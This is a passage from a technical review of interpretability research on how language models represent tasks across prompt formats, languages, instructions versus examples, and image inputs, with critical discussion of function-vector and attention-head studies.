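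This result is compatible with what Opiełka and colleagues found, because the two studies tested invariance to different changes. Yang, Campbell and colleagues changed the tokens and kept the layout, with carets between items and one line per example. Opiełka and colleagues changed the layout, the language and what the model had to do. A head can represent a rule in the same way for every choice of tokens and still represent it differently in a multiple-choice question. The results look like opposites especially because the symbolic induction heads are largely the same as function vector heads. The scores for the two kinds of head had a correlation of 0.86 across the heads of Llama 70B.

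It's also unclear how far the findings on random tokens apply to relations such as antonyms. Yang, Campbell and colleagues found the same three stages for verbal analogies based on antonyms and synonyms. Heads that scored highly for one rule on random tokens tended to score highly for the other, but the corresponding correlations for verbal analogies were low or negative. The stages seem general, but the heads involved may differ between relations.

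Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* found that the same three stages exist and work long before a model has enough examples to be accurate. Adding a function vector to a zero-shot prompt raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The vector largely replaced the induction stage, but it worked only if the later retrieval heads were intact. So a function vector doesn't provide the whole procedure. The difference between starting a task and adjusting one may depend partly on which stage the vector acts on.

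In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated why such invariance develops. They trained small transformers of around 90 million parameters from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. Three heads in the first layer passed both the causal test and the test of invariance to tokens. To measure how far a model relied on abstract roles, they replaced the average activity for one role with that for the other and counted how often the model switched to the opposite rule's answer.

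The result depended mostly on how varied the training data were. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models solved new problems but switched only 5% of the time, so they must have been using some other method. With 500 tokens or more, they switched nearly every time. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the switching rate with 100 tokens from 5% to 95%. When each token had the same role throughout training, the rate was close to zero, although the models still solved ordinary test problems almost perfectly. The architecture mattered much less, and even a plain network without attention switched 100% of the time.

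Li and Webb varied tokens and rules but not prompt formats. If their finding extends to formats, a model would be unlikely to use one representation for all formats unless its training data included the same relation in many of them, with no easy shortcut in any. Real training data may not meet that condition for antonyms, since lettered multiple-choice questions are probably a small and rather uniform part of it.

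## Task representations across languages

Translating a prompt usually changes less than turning it into multiple choice. A French antonym prompt can keep the layout of an English one, end with the same colon and still require the model to produce a word. Studies of this change often call a model's representations "language-agnostic", which can mean at least three things. For the French prompt that ends with "salé", they correspond to three questions:

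- **Word meaning:** does the model represent "salé" in the same way as "salty"?
- **Task:** does it represent "give the opposite" in the same way as in an English prompt?
- **Output language:** does its representation of the task include "answer in French"?

A model might use the same representation of a meaning in every language but still have separate representations for the tasks "give an English antonym" and "give a French antonym". Translation is especially confusing because the output language is part of the task. Whether English–French and English–German translation count as the same task depends on whether the task is defined as "translate" or as "translate into" a specific language.

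### Word meaning

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, one asking for "book" to be translated from German to Italian and the other for "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Up to layer 11, the model answered with the Chinese word for "lemon". Patching between layers 12 and 16 changed only the language, giving the Italian word for "lemon", and patching from layer 17 onward also changed the meaning, giving the Italian word for "book". The output language therefore reaches the last token a few layers before the meaning does. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work that found the opposite order when models recall facts.

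This result doesn't rule out a separate representation of "book" for each language. To test that, Dumas and colleagues averaged the representations of a word from prompts in several languages and inserted the average into another translation prompt. If each language had its own version, the average should be a mixture the model can't use. But the model translated the average better than a representation from a single language, perhaps because averaging removes ambiguities that a word has in only one language. Six other models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

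A model can represent meaning in a way that is shared across languages and still retain information about which language it is reading. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, recorded the activations of Llama 3.2 1B on European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each sentence and compared this average with the average for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of the sentences were closest to their own language's average. Martins and Dunn conclude that the middle layers are not language-agnostic, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

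An average over thousands of sentences contains very little about the content of any one of them, so a vector's distance to that average can't show how much meaning two translations share. The vectors for two translations can share a component for meaning even if each has a larger component for its language. Similarly, a function vector can contain a concept along with a larger component for the prompt format.

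The language component may also involve a fairly small part of the model's activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined the same model's features, which are patterns an auxiliary network extracts from its activity. These patterns often correspond to something recognizable. Only 540 of about two million features met the paper's criterion for being language-specific. Most of these were in the middle to late layers, while features common to 9–15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers.

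### A shared operation and a language-specific output

The antonym task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, is a useful example of how the parts can fit together. Researchers gave the model three prompts with the same meaning in English, French and Chinese, each asking for the opposite of "small". Roughly, the computation had three steps:

1. Early layers convert the words into features that are active in many languages. Other features keep track of which language the text is in.
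2. In the middle layers, antonym features combine with the features for "small" and activate features for "large". Much of this happens in the same way in all three languages.
3. Later layers combine "large" with the language features and produce "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent.

When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not the operation. The operation was therefore largely independent of the output language, although the replacement synonym features had to be six times stronger than normal. Of the 27 features in the multilingual part of the circuit, only 20 were active on all three prompts, and only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. English seemed to be the default,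 because the features for "large" had stronger direct effects on English words.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a similar output stage in other models, where intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers changes the output language.

The amount of sharing can also depend on how much text the model has read. In *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) compared the features active on English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences of a paragraph shared more active features than the first sentences did. In unrelated paragraphs the last sentences shared fewer, so position alone doesn't explain the increase. These results are preliminary, but they resemble the results for the concept vectors in Llama 3.1 70B, which grouped by surface features after one example and by concept after several.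 Comparing two languages with very short prompts could therefore underestimate how much they share.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found a comparable separation among attention heads. They had open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters translate whole sentences between English and ten other languages. To find the heads that carry the output language, they replaced the translations in the prompt's examples with correct translations into assorted other languages. To find the heads that carry the instruction to preserve meaning, they instead used random sentences in the right language. They then patched each head's activity from intact prompts into runs on the corrupted ones, as in the function vector experiments.

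In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning were mostly different. Their Jaccard index was 0.13, so about 23% of the heads in each set were also in the other, compared with 5% expected by chance. In each set, much the same heads mattered for all 20 translation directions.

Lasnier and colleagues also added the average outputs of about 1% of heads from each set to prompts that contained only the sentence to be translated. The model then translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Vectors from the meaning heads worked in other translation directions with little loss, while disabling the language heads left the model unable to answer in the right language. The output language in translation therefore seems to be a largely separate component that can be combined with a more general task of preserving meaning.

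### Translation vectors and unseen languages

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, tested whether a function vector for translating into one language also helps a model translate into others. They extracted vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in three multilingual models of 2 to 3 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya). They added each vector to zero-shot prompts for 120 English words. For each word and each of ten target languages, they checked how highly the model ranked the translation's first token among possible next tokens.

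On average, the correct tokens rose in the ranking in all ten languages, including seven that none of the vectors came from: Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. They rose most in the last five of these, where they had started much lower and had more room to rise. Adding the vector worked best in the model's middle layers, whichever language the vector came from.

A better rank is much weaker evidence than a correct answer. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a token can rise from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 and still have almost no chance of being the output. Such large changes also dominate the average. With 120 words, one of them improves the average rank by about 42 places, while a rise from second to first, which would change the answer, improves it by less than 0.01. A token can also rise because others fall. A vector that only made English words less likely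 would improve the rank of nearly every foreign word, including the correct translation.

The tokens that gained the most probability are therefore more informative. For "password", the vector raised Llama 3.2 3B's probability of the Spanish *contraseña* by 21 percentage points, while the Chinese, Japanese and Czech translations gained half a point or less. The vector promotes several languages at once, but very unevenly, and Spanish was one of the languages used to extract it. Some of the tokens that gained the most weren't translations. In Gemma 2 2B, they included "refrigerator" alongside *refrigerador* and *réfrigérateur* for "fridge", and "spoon" itself for "spoon". Part of the vector's effect may be to promote any word for the same thing.

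The attention heads with the largest indirect effects also overlapped heavily across the three translation directions. The top ten heads for all three directions included the same eight in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. This is far more overlap than chance would produce, but it isn't specific to translation, because Todd and colleagues had already built function vectors for many different tasks from one set of heads. A better baseline than chance would be the overlap between translation and another task, such as antonyms, in the same models.

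Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream lowered the ranks of correct translations, again in languages other than the one the vector came from. Accuracy on eleven standard benchmarks changed by no more than three points. The direction therefore matters for translation but isn't essential to the model's general abilities. The benchmarks don't show whether removing it would also impair other word tasks, such as giving synonyms.

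The way the heads were selected may explain part of the transfer. Laiyk and colleagues corrupted their prompts by shuffling the translations among the examples, so the translations were all still in French, German or Spanish. Because a shuffled prompt still makes the output language clear, patching does not have to restore it and will mostly select heads that match words by meaning. Lasnier and colleagues found their meaning heads in a similar way, and the vectors from those heads also transferred between languages. Corrupting the output language instead might have selected heads that transfer much less well.

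### Emotion labels in five languages

Classification allows a stricter measure than rank because researchers can score the answers. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, had models label the emotions in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian sentences. They extracted a function vector from five-shot prompts in each language and added it at several layers to zero-shot prompts in all five languages. They selected the attention heads used to build the vectors on a simpler task, in which the model picks its answer out of the prompt.

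They used two zero-shot prompts. The normal one included an explanation of the task and a list of the possible emotions. The other had no explanation and listed colours and countries as well as emotions, so it was unclear from the prompt which kind of label to give. The score is macro-F1, which balances wrong labels against missed ones and gives every emotion equal weight. The table shows Qwen 3 8B's scores as percentages, averaging the results for vectors from the other four languages.

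| Language of the sentences | Normal: no vector | Own-language vector | Other languages' vectors | Mixed labels: no vector | Own-language vector | Other languages' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 52.1 | 0.6 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 42.8 | 0.5 | 35.6 | 37.9 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 42.2 | 41.8 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 61.4 | 8.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
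| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 71.6 | 1.8 | 64.6 | 59.0 |

Vectors from another language produced about 95% of the improvement that own-language vectors did. Own-language vectors had their clearest advantage in Russian. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also improved with vectors from every language, though its gains on the normal prompts were mostly smaller.

However, this experiment hardly tests whether a vector carries an output language, because only the sentences changed language. The instructions, headings and labels, such as "anger" and "joy", were in English throughout. The model therefore always had to answer in English, and even the vectors from Russian examples came from prompts with English labels.

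The same design makes the vectors' similarity hard to interpret. The five languages' vectors had cosine similarities with one another of 0.94–0.96 in Qwen and 0.85–0.93 in Llama, which Xue and colleagues take as evidence of a shared task representation. But in Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for entirely different concepts were about as similar when the question type was the same. Prompts with the same English headings and labels could well produce similar vectors whatever the task. The missing baseline is a vector for another task in this layout, such as identifying a sentence's topic.

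The scores with mixed labels also don't show how much of the task transfers. Without a vector, Qwen answered "yellow" to a sentence about someone's heart dropping, and with a vector it answered "fear". The vector clearly conveyed that the label should be an emotion, but the model may have worked out which emotion from the sentence itself, using an ability it already had. The vector would still have transferred task information, but of a fairly simple kind.

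Xue and colleagues also added vectors to prompts that already had five examples. They describe the gains as consistent, but a comparison of their two results tables shows that 21 of the 25 combinations of example language and sentence language improved and four got slightly worse. The median gain was 1.6 points, and the largest was 13.9 points, for German sentences with English examples.

Matching the language of the sentence mattered much more for few-shot examples than for vectors. Without vectors, Qwen averaged 66.1 when the examples were in the same language as the sentence and 57.7 when they weren't. With vectors in the normal zero-shot prompts, the corresponding averages were 55.3 and 54.3. The vectors seem to keep a general signal that helps in any language but lose most of what makes same-language examples better. However, the two settings aren't fully comparable, because the zero-shot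 scores counted only the first token of the answer, while the few-shot scores allowed ten.

### Vectors for a language instead of a task

If language and task are separate components, it should be possible to isolate the language too. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, did this with pairs of texts that contain the same questions and answers in English and in another language. If $h_i^{\text{target}}$ and $h_i^{\text{English}}$ are the model's average activity at one layer on the two versions of text $i$, the language vector is

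$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{target}} - h_i^{\text{English}}\right)$$

Both versions use the same task, so anything the task contributes equally to both cancels out, but a function vector is meant to keep that shared contribution.

Kirtane and Huang tested the vectors on prompts with English examples and a question in another language. They added the vector to the model's activations on the prompt, usually at the examples, to make those activations more like the ones for examples in the question's language. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged over 12 languages. The distance between two languages is the cosine distance between their vectors.

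| Examples | Vector added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | 61.01% |
| English | Most distant language | 62.10% |
| English | Random direction | 62.43% |
| English | Nearest language | 63.59% |
| English | Own language | 65.87% |
| Question's language | None | 68.16% |

Adding one fixed vector closed about two thirds of the gap between English examples and examples in the question's language. Some of that gain may have little to do with language, since a random vector of the same length also helped a little. The nearest language's vector beat a random one by only about 12 answers out of 1,008, with 84 test questions per language. The own-language result is more convincing, with an average gain over no vector of 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 7.8) across three repetitions with different examples.

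The vectors also transferred between tasks. In Qwen 2.5 7B, vectors computed from a task about whether one sentence follows from another raised MGSM accuracy from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly more than MGSM's own vectors did.

This is roughly what equivariance would predict if switching language adds nearly the same vector for every task. But accuracy measures this only indirectly, and the model wrote its reasoning in English whatever the language of the question. A more direct test would add the language vector to an English function vector and check whether the result matches the function vector from prompts in the other language.

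### Language compared with multiple choice

Function vectors transfer better across languages than to multiple-choice prompts, as both the vectors' directions and the patching experiments in Llama 3.1 70B showed. This is consistent with the model using the same steps for French and English prompts before producing the answer in the appropriate language, whereas multiple choice adds other steps.

Function vectors can still carry the source language. For example, vectors from French prompts promoted French antonyms, but Opiełka and colleagues found this effect negligible in their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The translation and emotion studies tested function vectors only in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, so they may have found little trace of the source language partly because their models were small.

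The tasks in both studies made it hard to detect whether a task vector carries the language of its examples. One study counted translations into any of ten languages as improvements, and the other always used English labels. A task like giving antonyms would be more revealing, because the concept doesn't determine the language of the answer. If a vector from Russian examples raised the probability of "sweet" in an English prompt without changing that of the Russian word for it, the vector would represent the task but not the language of the examples.

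## Instructions compared with examples

Instructions and examples convey a task differently, but the rest of what the model has to do is the same. Both kinds of prompt can end with "Q: salty A:", so comparing them avoids the differences in answer and last token that complicate comparisons with multiple-choice prompts.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether instructions and examples rely on the same attention heads, though both tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on simple tasks such as antonyms, plurals and capitals. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) found that the heads were mostly different, with only 4 out of 20 shared. Yang and colleagues found that 73% were shared.

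### Function vectors from instructions

The standard procedure for function vectors relies on prompts with shuffled answers. An instruction contains no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues prepared their prompts differently:

1. A large model, Llama 3.1 405B, read examples of a task and wrote instructions for it, some short and some long. For antonyms, these included "Create an opposing term" and "Reverse the semantic meaning".
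2. For each smaller model under study, they kept the five instructions that gave the best accuracy.
3. To make the corrupted prompts, they swapped the whole instruction for uninformative text of about the same length and probability.

The rest of the procedure was standard, with 20 heads in each function vector. Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of uninformative text, each of which removes a different amount of information.

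| Replacement | Example for "Create an opposing term" | What the prompt still conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | "cabbage(path_info ===" | Nothing meaningful |
| A fragment from Wikipedia | "The adult cattle egret" | Ordinary English, but no task |
| An instruction for another task | "Provide the plural version" | A task, but the wrong one |

The experiments covered about 50 tasks and 12 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the best models, adding an instruction function vector to a prompt with neither instructions nor examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Real instructions still worked much better. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, answered 8% of queries correctly without an instruction and an average of 85% across the five best instructions.

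Each kind of vector worked best in the setting it came from. Example vectors were less effective in prompts without examples, and instruction vectors did poorly in prompts that had ten examples with shuffled answers.

Instruction vectors were also weaker in most base models, which have had no extra training on following requests. Poor instruction following doesn't fully explain this, because the base version of OLMo 2 7B answered 82% of queries correctly when given instructions, close to the tuned version's 84%, yet its instruction vectors were less effective. So a model can work out a task from an instruction even when the function vector method captures relatively little of how it does so. In three base models, vectors taken from the tuned version worked nearly as well as they did in the tuned version, which suggests that these base models could already use the task information in them.

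### How many heads the two styles share

In Llama 3.2 3B, 7 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also in the top 20 for examples, compared with 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. The numbers were the same for the base and tuned versions of each model.

Most of the heads therefore differ, but the overlap is far larger than chance would produce. Two random sets of 20 heads would share, on average, about 0.6 heads in the 3B model and 0.4 in the 8B model. Even if both sets came from the same quarter of the layers, the expected overlap would be only about 2.4 and 1.6. These numbers fit the description "partly overlapping mechanisms", which Davidson and colleagues also use, better than "different mechanisms".

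There is good reason to expect some real difference. Todd and colleagues found that the heads with the largest effects in few-shot prompts attend most strongly to the answers in the examples. An instruction prompt has no such answers, so heads that specialize in attending to them lack their usual input.

The overlap could also be low partly because of how the method ranks heads. The effects of instructions are spread over more heads. In the four Llama models that Davidson and colleagues examined most closely, the average effect of the ten strongest heads for examples was 2.7 to 6.5 times that of the ten strongest for instructions. When many heads have similar small effects, noise partly determines which of them make the top 20.

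The two rankings also come from prompts corrupted in different ways. A prompt with shuffled answers still shows that there is a task and that the answer should be, for instance, one English word, whereas replacing an instruction with random tokens removes both kinds of information. Heads that signal the presence of a task could therefore rank high for instructions but not for examples. An instruction for another task is the closest counterpart to shuffled answers, but the final instruction ranking averages over all three kinds of replacement. Davidson and colleagues report that the choice of replacement made little difference to the top heads overall, although one of the three gave somewhat different heads from the other two.

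A separate experiment removed heads instead of ranking them. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) describes a learned mask over a model's heads that tries to make it fail with examples and still succeed with instructions, or the reverse. The researchers fitted each mask on five tasks and tested it on a sixth. These are the results when the sixth task was forming plurals:

| Mask | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with instructions |
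|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Fitted to keep examples and lose instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Fitted to keep instructions and lose examples | 0% | 21% |

The second row shows a clean separation, since the model could still form plurals from examples after losing the ability to do so from instructions. The third row is much less clean, because accuracy with instructions fell by 77 points even though the mask was supposed to preserve it. This method can't show how many heads the two styles share. A mask that preserves one ability has to leave the shared heads intact, so a successful mask shows only that the other ability also needs some heads of its own.

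### Adding both vectors and swapping heads

If instruction and example vectors carry different information, adding both should work better than adding either one. It usually did, except in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the chosen layer seems to have been a poor fit for the vectors. But adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, and in some models this did about as well as adding one of each. Some of the gain therefore comes from strength alone, though the experiment doesn't show how much. The advantage of combining the two kinds of vector was clearer when they tested vectors outside their original setting or added them at the best layer for each model.

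They also built mixed vectors, borrowing a method from brain imaging, where researchers locate a region with one task and record its activity during another. One kind took the heads selected with instructions and used their average activity on examples. The other took the heads selected with examples and used their average activity on instructions. Both performed worse than ordinary function vectors, but instruction heads with example activity generally did better than the reverse.

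Davidson and colleagues conclude that a model given instructions uses heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, and that the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. They support this with the average effect of each set of heads in both kinds of prompt. The next table shows how many percentage points the probability of the right answer changed when they patched one head.

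| Model | Examples: example heads | Examples: instruction heads | Instructions: instruction heads | Instructions: example heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, instruction heads have a larger absolute effect in example prompts (0.29 to 0.41 points) than example heads have in instruction prompts (0.10 to 0.27 points). But the top heads generally have larger effects with examples, and the asymmetry reverses when effects are measured relative to the heads selected for each prompt style. Instruction heads have 16 to 25% of the example heads' effect in example prompts, while example heads have 28 to 50% of the instruction heads' effect in instruction prompts.

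Davidson and colleagues argue that larger effects in example prompts can't explain the asymmetry, because the median effect over all heads is higher for instructions. But that median is around a thousandth of a percentage point, so it mostly describes heads that do nothing. The better mixed vector also benefits from using activity from examples, which tends to be more effective. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence about which heads depend on which.

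They found that function vectors from the two styles differ, but they point out that a common representation could still exist that their method didn't find. They also left out six classification tasks because the instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer. Examples and instructions probably differ most in tasks like those.

### Heads whose output names the task

Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads by the meaning of their outputs. A language model's last step converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a single head's output to list the tokens that the output most resembles. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the list for one head in layer 16 includes "cities" and "towns" after both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", although neither word appears in the second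 prompt.

A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt if its ten highest-scoring tokens include at least one word from a prepared list. It counts for a whole prompting style if it meets this condition on at least 10% of that style's prompts. Yang and colleagues made one set of heads for each task and style, using prompts the model answered correctly, and measured how much the sets overlapped. They repeated the comparison in several other Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

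The same head can serve several tasks. The head that produces "cities" when the task is to name capitals produces "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Similar tasks shared many lexical task heads, while unrelated ones, such as translation, often had different heads. Since a head can produce different words for different tasks but the same words for one task in both styles, the overlap between styles includes what the heads produce as well as which heads are active.

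To test whether these outputs affect behaviour, Yang and colleagues averaged them over prompts of one style, either instructions or examples, and patched them into bare prompts, such as "Japan:", that the model had answered wrongly. Outputs from the two styles had similar effects. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect, even in the same heads. Depending on the task, the patches recovered between 10% and 90% of performance.

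Yang and colleagues multiplied the averages by a scaling factor, so these patches amplified the activity. In an experiment with computer code, when they moderately amplified heads associated with the word "Python", the model switched from JavaScript to Python in 90% of its completions. When they amplified the heads further, it wrote "Python" over and over. The results therefore show the effect the signal can have at higher strength, and its normal effect may be smaller.

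### Weak signals and competing tasks

Accuracy still varies widely between prompts, even if instructions and examples activate the same heads. Yang and colleagues attribute many failures to a weak signal from these heads, which were less active on prompts that led to wrong answers. Adding examples strengthened the signal, and in 14 of the 17 tasks accuracy rose along with the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

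Those are correlations, and a clearer prompt could improve both the signal and the answer independently. Stronger evidence comes from replacing the heads' outputs on failed prompts with their average outputs on successful ones. This corrected some wrong answers, and increasing the strength of the replacement corrected more. It also led more retrieval heads, whose outputs read as the answer itself (such as "Tokyo"), to give the right answer, and increased these heads' contribution to its score.

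Another task can override a weak signal, just as a loose association can. Yang and colleagues gave the model number pairs such as `[2,5] → 2` and `[4,3] → 4`, which fit both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number", then tested it on pairs where the two rules give different answers. Only the even number counted as correct, and accuracy was 0%, compared with 94% when the examples ruled out "pick the first number". Heads for "first" became more active and heads for "even" less active. The model's answers weren't really mistakes, because they followed a rule that fit every example. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the heads reflect the model's interpretation of the task than that they explain its errors.

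### What the words leave open

The word lists are the most subjective part of this method. Yang and colleagues chose them by hand, although lists from three commercial language models led to similar sets of heads. Some matches are also loose. The list for musical instruments includes "device" and "apparatus", and the heads for picking even numbers gave words such as "pair", "two" and "duo".

More seriously, many of the words describe the kind of answer instead of the relation. For 11 of the 17 tasks, the lists consist mainly of words for cities, countries, companies, currencies, sports and so on, or name the language to translate into. A head that gives "cities" may encode "the answer is a city" without encoding "the answer is the capital". The control with currencies can't distinguish these two possibilities, because currencies and capitals are different kinds of answer. A better control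 would patch in activity from a task such as "name the country's largest city". The objection doesn't apply to the lists for antonyms, synonyms, plurals, past tenses, and next and previous items, which do describe the relation or operation.

All 17 tasks have short, familiar names. Yang and colleagues note that a model could represent other tasks in a form that doesn't correspond to any word, which their method would miss. They also extended the method to two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. They found separate heads for "country" and "capital city", and activating both recovered 12–50% of performance.

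### Text, pictures and instructions

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, allow an even larger change of format. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) specified each of six tasks in three ways, using text examples, image examples or an instruction. For the task of naming a country's capital, a text example pairs "Greece" with "Athens", an image example pairs the Greek flag with "Athens", and the instruction is "The capital city of the country:".

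They patched task vectors from each kind of prompt into prompts that contained only a new query. This table gives the average accuracy for Idefics2 (8 billion parameters), the best of their three models.

| Source of the vector | Image queries | Text queries |
|---|---|---|
| Text examples | 51% | 65% |
| Image examples | 31% | 42% |

Vectors from text examples worked better than vectors from image examples even on image queries, perhaps because the model first has to recognize what each picture shows. Patching in the text vectors also worked better than putting the text examples in the prompt. When Luo and colleagues did the latter before an image query, accuracy was only 18%, and the model often described the image instead of doing the task.

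Vectors from instructions worked about as well on image queries as vectors from five text examples, as long as the scoring ignored capitalization, which the instructions didn't specify. Averaging the two vectors improved on the examples alone by 18%. Averaging doesn't strengthen the intervention the way Davidson and colleagues' sum does, so added strength is a less likely explanation for the gain. The gain still doesn't show that the two vectors represent the task differently, because averaging two noisy versions of the same representation would also help by cancelling some of the noise.

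Luo and colleagues call the task vector invariant to modality and format, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Vectors from text and image examples didn't work equally well, as they would have if the vectors were the same whatever their source. In a plot of these vectors, most tasks formed separate groups that contained both kinds, though the two food tasks overlapped. The plot didn't include vectors from instructions. The evidence for those is that they work and that the logit lens decodes many of them into similar words. For example, the vector for capitals gave "cities" and "headquarters" whether it came from text examples, image examples or an instruction.

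The vector from the currency instruction is an exception, because its top five tokens included no recognizable word for money. Patching with instruction vectors still produced the right currency for 22% of image queries, compared with none without a vector. A representation may therefore be able to specify a task even when its top tokens don't name it, though recognizable words could have appeared in another layer.

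### Different criteria, possibly different stages

Instruction and example prompts can use different function vector heads and still share lexical task heads, because these are different sets of heads. Yang and colleagues found little overlap between their lexical task heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the top 20 function vector heads. Function vector heads are selected by the size of their effects, and lexical task heads by the words they produce. The percentage for function vector heads comes from comparing two fixed lists of 20 heads used for all tasks, while the percentage for lexical task heads comes from comparing sets of any size, made separately for each task.

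Averaging over tasks could by itself keep many lexical task heads out of the function vector. Suppose a head raises the right answer's probability by 3 points on five tasks and does nothing on 45 others. Its average would be 0.3 points, less than half the average for the top 20 instruction heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The head would probably not make the top 20, even though it is important for those five tasks.

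The two kinds of head may also belong to different stages of one process. In the early stage, the model would identify the task, using some heads to process examples and others to process instructions. Later, it would represent the task in a common form, which lexical task heads express as words and retrieval heads use to find the answer. This fits with Yang and colleagues' suggestion that the initial detection of the task probably differs between the styles. It also fits with Davidson and colleagues' findings that the heads common to both of their lists tended to be in later layers, and that these heads' activity on instructions and examples became more alike with depth.

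In other research, heads that seemed to represent a whole ability have turned out to serve one step of it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examined a published list of "gaze heads" in a vision-language model, which earlier researchers had selected by where the heads attend while the model describes comic strips. These heads read the relevant part of the image. The list included only 4 of the 16 heads that relayed information and none of the 16 that determined the language of the answer.

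The split resembles the one between function vectors and concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues also found activity that was stable across formats when they selected heads by what the heads represent, and format-specific activity when they selected heads by their effect. But lexical task heads and concept heads may not be the same, because amplifying lexical task heads could make a model perform a task in a bare prompt, where concept vectors did almost nothing.

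No experiment has yet connected function vector heads to lexical task heads, so they could also work in parallel. Researchers could test this by adding an instruction vector and an example vector to separate bare prompts and checking whether both activate the same lexical task heads. They could then add each vector again while holding those heads at their normal activity for a bare prompt. Both vectors should lose much of their effect if the stages are connected, but should work about as well as before if the heads work in parallel.

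## Reworded templates and renamed answer labels

Some format changes barely change what the model has to do. Rewording "The opposite of hot is" as "What is the antonym of hot?" changes only the text around the query, and renaming answer labels, for instance from "true" and "false" to "cat" and "dog", affects only the words the model chooses between. Most of the evidence suggests that task representations transfer between formats this similar, although some of the tests are easier to pass than they seem.

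### Eight templates for each task

Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, all open-ended and in English. The antonym templates included "The opposite of hot is", "antonym(hot) =", "What is the antonym of hot?" and "Antonym relation: hot maps to". The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

To make a vector for one template, Nadaf averaged the residual stream at the last token over 15 prompts with five examples each, then subtracted the average for the same 15 queries without examples. Nadaf calls these differences function vectors, although they use the whole residual stream rather than summing the outputs of selected heads. Nadaf then tested each vector on prompts without examples, in its own template and in the seven others. The tests in other templates covered 56 source–target pairs per task and 4,032 across all tasks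 and models.

The table shows the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the nine tasks where steering reached at least 10%.

| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonym | 20% | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Capital of a country | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Colour of an object | 3% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
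| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Upper case | 7% | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| First letter | 17% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

On most tasks, changing the template made little difference. Transfer was also no better between two templates of the same style, such as two questions, than between different styles. Translation is the main exception. Vectors from the same template added about 27 points to the score without a vector, and vectors from other templates added only about 10, so nearly two thirds of the benefit was lost. (These gains are approximate, because Nadaf measured the scores without a vector separately.)

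Nadaf attributes failures like this mostly to weak vectors rather than to a mismatch between templates. The vector from "Given the word hot, the antonym is" gave 92% accuracy in its own template, while the one from "hot has the opposite meaning of" gave 10%. Across all six models, a vector's accuracy in its own template correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy in other templates. Part of this correlation reflects differences between tasks, since a task that is easy to steer tends to have high scores in every template.

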